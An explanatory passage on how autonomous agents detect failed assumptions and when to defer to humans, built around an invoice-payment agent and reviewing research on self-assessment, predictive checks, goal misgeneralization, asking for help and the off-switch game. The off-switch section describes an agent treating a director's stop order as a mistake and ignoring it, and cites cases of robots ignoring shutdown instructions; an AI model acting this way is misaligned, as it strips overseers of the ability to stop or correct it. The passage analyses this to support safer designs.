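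Conditioning only compares explanations with each other, so it can give nearly all the probability to the better of two very bad ones without any sign of a fault. Both explanations made the observed frauds extremely improbable. A separate test of the model could detect this, but dividing by P(E) removes that information from the final credences. The agent has the same problem as one that uses default rules and cannot express the exception, but it also reports great confidence.

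One precaution is a *catch-all* hypothesis, which stands for everything the agent has not thought of. If it starts with a probability of one in a million and predicts that each bill has a 50 percent chance of being fraudulent, nearly all the probability has moved to it after the 40 bills. Like McCarthy's "something else wrong", it warns the agent of a problem without identifying the cause. Its predictions are hard to justify, however. An unknown explanation makes no definite forecast, so the designer has to invent one, and that choice determines which surprises set off the warning. This catch-all would react to a burst of fraud but miss a rise from 0.1 to 2 percent for a long time.

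### When the agent learns of a new possibility

Sometimes a colleague points out an explanation the agent had never considered. Economists and philosophers call this *growing awareness*. It differs from ordinary learning because the agent gains a possibility where conditioning would remove some. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it, *reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities:

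P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Suppose a bill arrives with changed bank details. The agent assigns a probability of 85 percent to a genuine change and 15 percent to forgery by an outsider. It then realizes that an employee of the company could have made the change, and assigns this 10 percent. The probabilities of the first two explanations shrink in proportion, to 76.5 and 13.5 percent, so the ratio between them remains 17 to 3. The rule does not determine the 10 percent assigned to the new explanation.

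Anna Mahtani has objected that the result depends on how we describe the old possibilities. Before the realization, "forgery by an outsider" and "fraud" covered the same cases as far as the agent knew, so each had a probability of 15 percent. Afterwards they cover different cases, and if the ratio of genuine changes to outsider forgery stays at 17 to 3, the ratio of genuine changes to fraud falls to 76.5 to 23.5. The agent cannot preserve both ratios, so the rule needs a further principle about which descriptions to carry over.

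Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson raise the more basic objection that a new possibility may be relevant to the old ones. Suppose the agent has always taken a match with the supplier file as evidence that a bill is genuine, and now realizes for the first time that somebody could alter the file. On past figures, the odds that a matching bill is genuine are 979 to 1. If the file were worthless as a check, they would be only 249 to 1, the odds for known suppliers in general. An agent that takes the new possibility seriously should move some way towards the lower figure. Under reverse Bayesianism, it has to keep the odds at 979 to 1, much as the AGM agent had to keep its belief under Vacuity.

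A defender of the rule can reply that the agent has first become aware of tampering, which changes no ratios, and then learned that tampering is a realistic danger, to which it should respond by conditioning. This reply preserves the rule but makes it much less useful, because the second step changes the ratios that matter. The safer procedure for the invoice agent is to return to its credences from before the match, add the possibility that the file was altered, and reassess how strong the match is as evidence. It can do this only if it has kept the evidence as well as the resulting credence.

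## How an agent can notice that an assumption has failed

If the invoice agent learns that somebody has tampered with the supplier file, default logic, truth maintenance and conditioning can each determine what it should stop believing, but none of them gives the agent a way to find out about the tampering. To detect a failed assumption, a designer can list the agent's assumptions and test them, compare the agent's predictions with what happens, or test whether any explanation the agent can consider fits what it observes.

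### Checking listed assumptions

*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called *assumption-alignment tracking*. The designer lists the assumptions behind each of a robot's decision-making programs and writes a small test, or checker, for each one. The paper's simulated robot drives through a maze to a charger, guided by an overhead camera. One program maps the maze, another plans a path and a third controls the wheels. The mapping program relies on the camera image having little noise, and the controller relies on the robot moving straight when it drives forward. Some checkers test results instead, such as whether the robot is approaching the charger at the expected rate.

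The robot uses the checkers as follows:

1. At each time step, every checker returns true or false.
2. For each assumption, the robot keeps a running average, with a weight of 70 percent on the latest result and 30 percent on the previous average.
3. It finds the 15 moments in its past runs whose averages most resemble the current ones.
4. For each of these moments, it looks up the ratio between the time the run really took and the time the robot would normally have predicted. It applies these ratios to its current prediction.

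This gives a range of likely completion times, and therefore a probability of reaching the charger on time. A failed check does not automatically count as a failed task, which is sensible because many violations are harmless.

Gautam and colleagues varied the camera's noise and distortion and the wheels' speed and bias across 41 simulations in each of four mazes. Runs with more assumption violations took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. After training on two mazes, the method could tell successful runs from failed ones in the other two. Early in a run, it did so better than a prediction based on the robot's progress, which cannot reveal a problem until it has slowed the robot.

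Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, changed the conditions partway through a run. When they added camera noise after 60 seconds, the chance of success predicted from the checkers fell at once, while the one predicted from progress took much longer to adjust. In another run, they damaged a wheel so badly that the robot moved in circles when it tried to go straight. The checkers detected the violation, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time because the damage was at least twice as severe as anything in its past runs. In a third test, they added walls to a grid maze. One checker detected the change a step later, but another stopped reporting a violation at the same moment, so the total number of violations stayed the same and an alarm based on that total would have missed the new walls.

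*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment that estimates whether the robot's self-assessment is correct. One of its inputs is the average distance between the current case and the most similar cases in training. If a wheel is damaged more severely than in any past run, this distance should be large and should serve as a warning not to trust the prediction.

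For the invoice agent, a useful checker would test whether any entry in the supplier file has changed without an approved edit. It would detect changes made by criminals and by the software fault that copies each incoming account number into the file. A failed check would give a truth maintenance system the justification for "the file has been tampered with", and the payments that depend on the file would lose their support. But the check itself depends on the assumption that criminals cannot forge the record of approvals.

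Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) object in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that the assumptions behind a complex system may be too numerous to list or check. The checks could need more computation than the decisions they protect, and a designer cannot know in advance which assumptions will matter. An agent can also go wrong without violating any assumption, for instance by exploiting a loophole in its objective. The difficulty of listing and checking assumptions is the qualification problem again, now as a matter of engineering work. The maze robot supports the objection, since its decision-making programs took 1,100 lines of code and the tracking took more than 2,700. Even then, Gautam and colleagues left out a check on the camera's position because it was too difficult to write.

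Their results also suggest a partial answer, because failures spread. A noisy camera produces an inconsistent map, so a check on the map can reveal a camera fault that nobody listed. Every subset of the checkers that Gautam and colleagues tried predicted success about as well as the others once the robot was a tenth of the way through its run, but checks on results were less accurate at the start. In payments, a supplier's complaint that its money never came is also a check on results, and waiting for it could be expensive. The spread of failures also makes them harder to diagnose. For example, camera noise often made the maze robot conclude that its wheels were faulty.

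Israelsen and colleagues prefer to simulate a task's likely outcomes and compare them with a standard that the user sets. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) describes an experiment in which 255 people decided whether to send out a simulated delivery truck. They scored considerably better when they saw the truck's assessment of its own chances of success. But these assessments assumed that the truck's model of its task was correct, so the experiment is evidence that people can use such reports, but not that a system can tell when its model is wrong.

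### Comparing predictions with observations

A *predictive check* can expose a false assumption that nobody has listed. The designer picks a quantity that the agent can observe, and the agent uses its current model to calculate the probability of each value. After observing the quantity, the agent adds the probabilities of the observed value and every more extreme one. If this sum, called a *tail probability*, falls below a chosen threshold, the agent raises an alarm.

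Take again the invoice agent that considers only two fraud rates for bills matching the supplier file, 0.1 percent and 1 percent, and finds them equally likely. It pays 40 matching bills and later learns that two were fraudulent. At a fraud rate *r*, the probability of exactly *k* frauds is:

C(40, *k*) × *r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(40 − *k*)

If the fraud rate is 1 percent, the chance of no frauds is 66.9 percent and the chance of exactly one is 27.0 percent, which leaves 6.1 percent for two or more. If the rate is 0.1 percent, the chance of two or more is 0.08 percent. The agent considers the two rates equally likely, so it averages 6.1 and 0.08 percent and gets a tail probability of 3.1 percent. This is below its threshold of 5 percent, so it raises an alarm.

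If 20 of the 40 bills were fraudulent, the probability of finding at least that many would be about 10⁻²⁹ even at the higher rate of 1 percent. Conditioning on this evidence would still make the agent almost certain that the rate was 1 percent, because conditioning only compares the two rates with each other. The predictive check shows that neither rate is credible.

A predictive check can also detect that something expected has stopped happening. In the past, 2 percent of invoices from known suppliers had changed bank details, but under the copying fault every invoice matches the file. If the old rate still held, the chance of *n* matches in a row would be 0.98^*n*, which falls below 5 percent at 149 invoices. An agent that counted mismatches would then have reason to suspect its comparison. The count would not identify the cause, and somebody would have had to think of keeping it.

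### False alarms and misses

Making an alarm more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, as the table shows for batches of 40 matching bills. The last two columns show the results if the true fraud rate is still 0.1 percent or has risen to 5 percent.

| Frauds needed for an alarm | Tail probability in the agent's model | False alarms if the rate is still 0.1% | Misses if the rate is now 5% |
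|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 3.9% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.08% | 39.9% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.001% | 67.7% |

Larger batches can reduce both kinds of error. If the agent waits for 200 bills and raises an alarm at three frauds, it gives a false alarm about 0.1 percent of the time and misses the change about 0.2 percent of the time. But if the change has happened, the agent will have paid about ten fraudulent bills by the end of the batch.

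Watching more quantities also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an agent monitors 20 independent quantities and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the agent does in response. Stopping all payments would be expensive, but rerunning a calculation takes very little computing time.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, use alarms in this cheaper way. Their simulated robot has to deliver cargo to one of three places without hitting too many craters. Before setting out, it simulates the task and picks the destination with the best estimated chance of success. On the way, it compares the numbers of craters and dust zones within its sensor range with the numbers it predicted. For each count it computes a *surprise index*, the total probability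 of all outcomes less probable than the one it observed:

SI(*e*) = the sum of *p*(*x*) over every outcome *x* with *p*(*x*) < *p*(*e*)

If either index falls below 0.05, the robot runs the simulation again from its current position and may change its destination.

Conlon and colleagues ran 100 deliveries under each condition. When the robot's map was accurate, robots that assessed their chances once did as well as robots that could reassess them, and both did better than robots that picked a destination at random. When the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge, the robots that could reassess made significantly more deliveries than either other group. Because the sensor had a range of ten squares, the robot could reassess its chances before it reached an obstacle.

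The failed assumption in this experiment was fairly easy to repair. The robot's simulator already included craters and their effects, and it used the same rules of movement as the real environment. Only the locations on the map were out of date, so the robot's forecasts could improve as soon as it saw the new obstacles. If a forecast fails because of something the simulator cannot represent, running the simulator again will produce another bad forecast.

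### Testing whether any explanation fits

A robot can run into the same difficulty when it tries to learn what people want. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes it to correct its path. The robot interprets each push using features it knows about, such as the cup's distance from the table, and changes how much weight it gives them. Suppose a person pushes the arm because she wants it farther from her body, but the robot has no feature for that distance. If her push also brings the arm slightly closer to the table, the robot concludes that she wants the cup lower.

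The robot assumes that people tend to choose pushes with a low cost, where the cost includes both the resulting path and the person's effort. The probability of a push is proportional to *e*^(−β × cost). If β is 0, people push at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably they choose the best push. Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each push instead, because a push that looks random under every preference the robot can represent probably reflects a preference it cannot represent. Their estimate is:

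β̂ = *k* / (2(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²))

Here *u* is the person's push, *u*\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and *k* is the number of dimensions a push has. Someone who wants the cup lower will push almost straight down, so *u* is close to *u*\* and the estimate, β̂, is high. Someone who pushes sideways and happens to lower the cup has used much more force than lowering it required. For example, suppose *k* is 7 and the squared size of the push is 10 units. If the squared size of the smallest sufficient push is 9, β̂ is 3.5, but if it is 1, β̂ is only about 0.4.

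The robot then converts β̂ into a probability that it can explain the push, based on recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The higher this probability, the more the robot learns from the push. If the probability is zero, it learns nothing.

Twelve people each corrected the arm while it followed a fixed path. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what the person was correcting. In a second study, 12 participants taught the robot four tasks, using both the new method and one with a fixed β. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method kept its movements significantly closer to the desired ones. When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding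 what they wanted. This is expected, since the method prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson but does not supply the missing feature.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm along the whole path. The robot considered 19 ways of weighting three features (efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop) and nine values of β. Twelve people gave demonstrations for each of four situations:

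| What people were demonstrating | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right preference for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from the person's body | No | Low confidence in every preference |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave high confidence that people wanted to avoid the laptop |
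| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right answer from all 12 |

In the third situation, the robot missed the problem in some demonstrations, because paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop and so gave it a good explanation that was wrong. The other paths ignored the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations reduced the robot's confidence. The fourth situation came close to a false alarm. The robot's formula favoured dropping the cup to table height at once and keeping it there, but most people lowered it gradually, so each demonstration looked like a poor attempt. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing preference from a wrong assumption about how people act.

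Bobu and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their method to be that a robot with more explanations available is more likely to find one that fits any particular input. Suppose the invoice agent began each batch of 40 bills by treating every fraud rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Each possible number of frauds would then have the same probability, 1 in 41, and the chance of 20 or more would be 51 percent. A predictive check would find nothing unusual about a disastrous batch, because the agent did not expect any number of frauds more than another. A narrower range of explanations makes failures easier to detect but also more common. Bobu and colleagues recommend collecting more varied evidence, since a wrong explanation that fits one demonstration is less likely to fit them all.

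The robot also needs a policy for inputs it cannot explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest it might stop and ask for clarification when it works jointly with a person, or ignore the correction and continue when it only assists one. Ignoring the correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it is dangerous if the person is trying to prevent harm. An agent that handles money has more reason to pause than to carry on when it cannot explain an instruction.

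### The coin that the agent did not represent

All these methods depend on the agent having some record of what has changed. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when it has none. The study tested whether asking for help could limit the damage from *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but not in use. The tests used CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters.

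During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent could reach it by running right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Trinh and colleagues trained a second agent, the supervisor, on levels like those in the test, and had it choose the first agent's next action whenever the first agent asked for help. They ran each method on 1,000 test levels and compared how often the agent reached the coin when it spent the same share of time steps asking for help.

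The first experiments used five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as the probability of its most likely action. The agent asked for help whenever the measure passed a threshold based on that measure's values in training. All five methods did better than never asking, with no significant difference between them. But the agent asked mostly when it reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It had little doubt about what to do at the coin, because its rule to keep moving right still applied. It became uncertain only at the wall, when the level did not end as it always had in training.

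Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which learns to map normal observations close to a central point and rates an observation as more unusual the farther it lands from that point. On the raw game images, it did barely better than the measures of uncertainty, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal features, the numbers its neural network computes from each image.

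Trinh and colleagues also tested an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step. It did significantly better than the uncertainty-based methods and about as well as the anomaly detector on internal features. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the supervisor has a chance to guide the agent before it passes the coin. The detector's requests were also spread out, and the researchers found no connection between these requests and the coin's appearance.

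To test whether better timing was possible, two further systems were trained directly on the test levels to decide when the supervisor should take over. Neither would be a practical trigger, because a designer normally has no access to the conditions in which an agent will fail. Both did far better than the other methods, and even better than the supervisor playing alone. The system that saw the raw images asked for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The system that saw only the agent's internal features asked 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was in the test levels.

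Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features did not represent the coin. The agent didn't need to represent it, because running right earned the full reward in every training level. The evidence is indirect, and trying to read the coin's position from the features would test the conclusion more directly. In the terms of default logic, the agent had a rule to keep moving right. If Trinh and colleagues are right, the fact that should have blocked this rule, "the coin is here", could not enter *W*, and neither a threshold on the agent's uncertainty nor a detector applied to its internal features could have recovered it.

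The invoice agent could fail in the same way. If every invoice in its training data came from the supplier's own email address, representing addresses would not help a network trained only to predict fraud. When an invoice later came from an unfamiliar address, a monitor that read only the network's internal features might miss the change, but one that read the email itself could still detect it.

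### Later tests on more tasks

The CoinRun agent was a small network trained to play only that game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent could hand control to an expert and take it back at any step, and its score included a penalty for using the expert. As in practice, the agent had no contact with the expert during training.

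The threshold is hard to choose because the designer cannot try out the trigger under test conditions. Danesh and colleagues simulate those conditions using the training tasks. They train a deliberately weak copy of the agent on only a few of the tasks, use the fully trained agent as the expert, and keep the threshold that gives the best result. Methods that used this procedure came first in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the designer has to know roughly how badly the agent will perform in use, and Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not build a suitable weak copy.

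No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. In several, asking at random, with a probability chosen by the same procedure, beat more sophisticated methods. Triggers based on the agent's uncertainty did significantly better than the anomaly detector in 10 environments, so the detector's advantage in the CoinRun study did not generalize.

Danesh and colleagues also trained triggers directly on the test conditions to find out how much better the methods could be. These triggers did substantially better than the practical methods in 10 environments. Giving the practical methods perfect information for choosing a threshold helped little in most environments, so the main weakness was in the triggers themselves, which reduce each situation to one score and compare it with a cutoff. In 15 environments, the specially trained triggers did better when given the raw observations than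 when given only the agent's internal information. This agrees with the CoinRun result and suggests that an agent trained only to do a task often fails to encode what it would need to recognize its own limits.

Random asking does well in these tests partly because it does not require the agent to notice anything. It can also limit how long a failed rule is likely to go unnoticed. Suppose criminals alter the supplier file so that half of the matching bills are fraudulent, and a person who can recognize the frauds checks a random tenth of all matching bills. Each bill then has a 5 percent chance of exposing the failure, regardless of what the agent can represent. On average, the person discovers the failure at the 20th bill, after the agent has paid about nine fraudulent ones.

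## Deciding when to hand over to a human

Retraction changes what an agent believes, but it doesn't settle who should make the decision. Whether deferring to a human is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble it would be to ask. An agent can therefore be right to ask somebody about an invoice it still believes is genuine, or to pay one it has stopped believing is genuine.

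Suppose paying a fraudulent invoice loses $2,000, asking a colleague takes $20 of their time, and asking always prevents the loss. If the probability of fraud is *p*, paying without asking has an expected loss of 2,000*p* dollars. Asking is worthwhile when this exceeds $20, which happens when *p* is above 1 percent.

When the bank details have changed, *p* is 15 percent and the expected loss is $300, so the agent should ask. But the invoice is 85 percent likely to be genuine, and an agent that accepts any claim with a probability of at least 80 percent would keep treating it as genuine. It should defer without retracting anything. The 15 percent figure is based on only 20 invoices, but its whole confidence interval, from 3 to 38 percent, is above 1 percent.

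Now suppose the invoice is for $50 and the agent's threshold for acceptance is 90 percent. The agent no longer accepts that the invoice is genuine, but the expected loss is only $7.50, so it should pay without asking. (The calculation changes if a thief is using a small bill to get a new account number into the file, because later payments would go to the same account.)

The table applies three policies to the 1,000 past invoices, at $2,000 for each fraud.

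| Policy | Questions | Cost of questions | Frauds paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | $0 | 4 | $8,000 |
| Ask when bank details have changed | 20 | $400 | 1 | $2,400 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | $20,000 | 0 | $20,000 |

Under the cheapest policy, one fraudulent invoice goes through. Its details had not changed, and the risk of fraud on such invoices is about 0.1 percent, so asking a person about it would have cost ten times the expected loss.

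### Acting first or asking first

A designer can write deferral as a default in two ways. Let K again mean that the invoice comes from a known supplier, P that the agent pays without asking, and A that it asks a person before paying. A program compares the bank details with the supplier file and records "match" or "mismatch".

- **Act first:** K : (P and not mismatch) / P. The agent pays unless it has a reason to ask.
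- **Ask first:** K : (A and not match) / A. The agent asks unless it has a reason to pay.

While the program works, it records a result for every invoice, so both rules lead to the same 20 questions. They lead to different outcomes when it records nothing.

| Comparison program | Act first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 20 questions, 1 fraud paid | 20 questions, 1 fraud paid |
| Has crashed and records nothing | No questions, 4 frauds paid | 1,000 questions, no frauds paid |
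| Always records "match" | No questions, 4 frauds paid | No questions, 4 frauds paid |

Questions normally arise for one invoice in 50, so after a crash, ten questions in a row would alert somebody at a cost of $200. The company would be unlikely to let the system go on to ask about all 1,000 invoices, which would cost $20,000 to prevent $8,000 of fraud. Under the act-first rule, nobody learns of the crash until a fraud comes to light. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin was in effect acting first, because it detected nothing unusual that would trigger a question.

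Asking first does not protect against a false reassurance, such as the copying fault that makes every invoice match. The designer could require a better reason to pay, such as a telephone confirmation of the account within the past year. If 300 of the 1,000 invoices lacked one, the questions would cost $6,000, more than the total cost of asking only about changed details. A company might reasonably pay that much if it distrusted its supplier file, but the past record does not justify the expense.

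### Learning when some errors are permanent

An ask-first agent is useful only if its questions become rarer as it learns. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this is possible for an agent that cannot learn by trial and error because some errors are irreparable. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a supervisor, who shows the action they would take in that situation. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities across all *T* steps. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the supervisor's answers. Its *regret* is the supervisor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

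The agent needs some way to apply an answer to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Write μ(*s*, *a*) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *m*(*s*) for the supervisor's action there. Then for some constant *L* and any two situations:

|μ(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *m*(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *s* and *s*′)

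Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks its supervisor for help shrinks toward zero, there are cases in which catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the supervisor would always avoid it. In their example, situations lie along a line divided into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk that is greatest in the middle of the section. The agent can't infer the safe action in one section from the safe action in another.

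With *L* equal to 1 and 10,000 sections, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about no more than a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest and is wrong about 450,000 times. Each mistake carries little risk, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

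The result changes if the supervisor follows a policy from a known family that is simple enough to learn when errors do no harm. For example, the agent's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as *T* grows if the family has a finite *VC dimension* and no narrow range of situations is too likely to come up. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations to which the family can assign two actions in every possible combination.

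Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also do useful work in a world their actions change. Regret now compares the agent's total reward with what the supervisor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that ruins its prospects on the first day therefore gets no credit for making the best of what remains. It works as follows:

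1. An ordinary learning algorithm, trained on the answers to occasional random questions, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for an earlier situation within a distance ε in which it found the case unfamiliar, asked, and saw the supervisor take the proposed action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks, does what the supervisor would do, and stores the answer.

This is an ask-first rule in which a close precedent is the reason to act. With *n* features describing each situation, the bounds are:

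regret ≤ *C* × *L* × *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) × (*d* log *T* + 1/σ)

questions ≤ *C* × *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) × (*d* + 1/σ + *D*)

Here *C* is a constant, *d* is the VC dimension, and σ decreases as the situations can cluster more. *D* is the expected *n*th power of the greatest distance between two situations the agent meets.

The proof separately limits the number of mistakes and the risk each one adds. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and because the agent acts only near a precedent, no mistake adds more than *L*ε to the risk. With one feature and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks about 32,000 random questions and makes about 32 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.1 percent to the risk, so together they add at most about 3 percent. The number of questions about unfamiliar situations is also limited, because each answer makes similar situations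 familiar.

The last step of the proof uses the safety guarantee to derive one about reward. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts: how much worse the agent's situations are than those the supervisor would have reached, and how much worse its actions are in the situations it reaches. They show that the sum is at most *T* + 1 times a bound on the total catastrophic risk. Since that risk shrinks towards zero, the average regret per step does too.

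These bounds are weak when situations have many features. The next table shows *T* raised to the exponent in the bounds, as a share of a million steps.

| Features | Exponent | Share of steps with a question, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% |
| 32 | 65/66 | 81% |

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, but they expect that starting from existing data would considerably reduce the number of questions. An invoice agent with 1,000 past cases would have such data.

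The similarity assumption is hard to satisfy because the agent has to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an encoding that records only size will treat different cases as alike. Account numbers have the same problem, since two that differ in one digit may belong to the supplier and a thief.

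The supervisor's policy is also fixed, so the right answer for a given situation never changes. This setup excludes the failure that matters most for retraction. After criminals alter the supplier file, a matching invoice may look exactly like one the supervisor approved in March, and the agent will pay it because of that approval. A designer could add the date as a feature, so that old answers gradually stop counting as close to new cases, but the agent would then have to keep asking the supervisor.

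Finally, the theorems measure the agent only against its supervisor. If the supervisor approves frauds, an agent with no regret will approve them too. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application needs a supervisor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the application if no such supervisor exists.

### Uncertainty about what people want

An agent may know all the relevant facts about a bill and still not know whether its employer wants it to pay. The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell published in 2017, shows why this uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth *U* to her, and switching off is worth 0. She knows *U*. The robot is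 trying to serve her interests but has only a probability distribution over *U*.

Acting at once is worth the expected value of *U*, the value of the action, and switching off is worth 0. If the human lets the robot proceed exactly when *U* is positive, waiting for her decision is worth the expected value of the larger of *U* and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better than both if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

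Suppose the invoice agent could pay a bill early. Paying early is worth $100 to the finance director if she values the supplier's goodwill, but it costs her $60 if she needs the cash. The agent estimates a 60 percent chance that she values the goodwill. Paying at once therefore has an expected value of $60 − $24 = $36. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of $60, because the agent would pay early only if she wanted it to. The $24 difference is slightly more than the $20 it costs to ask her, so asking is worthwhile.

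The advantage shrinks if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 60 − 84*e*, so even a free question stops being worthwhile once *e* exceeds about 29 percent. For an agent that is 95 percent sure she values goodwill, acting is worth $92 and waiting 95 − 98*e*, so the agent should wait only if she errs less than about 3 percent of the time. An agent therefore has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

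The director's error rate also affects how the agent interprets an order to stop. Suppose the 95 percent confident agent waits anyway, and the director, who is wrong 10 percent of the time, tells it not to pay. After conditioning on the order, the agent still puts the chance that she values goodwill at 68 percent, so it concludes that the order is probably a mistake. Paying would have an expected value of about $49, so an agent that simply maximized expected value would ignore her order.

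A misspecified model can leave the agent with no reason to defer. The director may want to hold the payment because she is negotiating a refund, but the agent can consider only cash and goodwill as motives. If its records show plenty of cash, it will be nearly certain that she wants to pay early and will treat her refusal as a mistake. In 2018 Ryan Carey gave examples in which errors in a robot's model of human preferences lead it to ignore an instruction to shut down.

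One remedy is for the agent to suspect a missing motive when none of the motives it considers explains an order well, as Bobu and colleagues did with pushes on a robot arm. A more dependable remedy is to make "stop when told to" a strict rule that the agent follows regardless of what it calculates. The agent will then obey some mistaken orders, but in this example it misses out on only $100 each time.

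### Finding out which rule to change

When a person tells an agent that something is wrong, the agent still has to work out whether to change a fact, a rule or a priority. In *Using Default Logic to Create Adaptable User Models for Behavior Support Agents*, Wolff, de Boer and colleagues design a scheduling assistant that helps its user find time for exercise. They write its model of the user in a default logic with priorities. The set *W* contains facts and goals, such as exercising once a day. Defaults describe what the user might do and when, and their ordering represents her preferences.

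Each extension that achieves the goals is a possible schedule. In the example, the user can jog, go to the gym or read in the morning, and jog or read in the afternoon. She could also have coffee with a friend in the afternoon, but the assistant assumes by default that the friend is busy. Three schedules achieve the goals: jog then read, gym then jog, or read then jog.

When the advice does not suit the user, the kind of mismatch determines the repair:

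| What is wrong | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | She can do the same activity twice in a day | Remove or replace the fact |
| A belief about what usually holds | The gym is not an option | Remove the default |
| A goal | She plans to read every Saturday | Add the goal and the ways to achieve it |
| A preference | She would rather go to the gym than jog | Change the ordering |
| The current context | Her friend is free for coffee | Revise the facts |
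| A context the assistant did not know about | She does not jog in the rain | Add a default for rain and give it a priority |
| Her condition | She is too ill to exercise | Revise the facts to exclude exercise |
| The range of options | She asks whether she could avoid jogging | Add an extension without jogging and keep the others |

If it rains, the new default leaves one schedule, with the gym in the morning and reading in the afternoon. On a dry day the old suggestions return.

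Suppose the user says only "no jogging today". Her reason may be rain, illness, or a new preference for the gym. If the reason is rain but the assistant changes its record of her preferences, it will rank jogging too low on dry days. If she is ill, that fact contradicts her goal of exercising once a day, and Wolff and colleagues warn that revising to resolve such a contradiction may remove statements that express her goals. Somebody would then have to restore the goal when she recovers.

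The framework depends on the user's help at this point. Wolff and colleagues assume that the agent can identify the cause of a mismatch by talking with her, and they leave the design of that conversation to other work. This is a large assumption, because she knows that she does not want to jog but may not know which default produced the suggestion. The agent therefore also has to explain its reasoning in terms she understands. The conversation also never starts if bad advice looks reasonable to her.

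Wolff (2023), in *Using Non-Monotonic Logics to Create a Dynamic Framework*, wants the agent to start some of these conversations itself when it finds a conflict or a gap in its knowledge. She would also prevent users from changing some information. In her example of an assistant for people with diabetes, users can change the kind of exercise they prefer but cannot delete the goal of being active. Without such limits, a user could add and remove defaults in ways that leave the agent with nothing to suggest.

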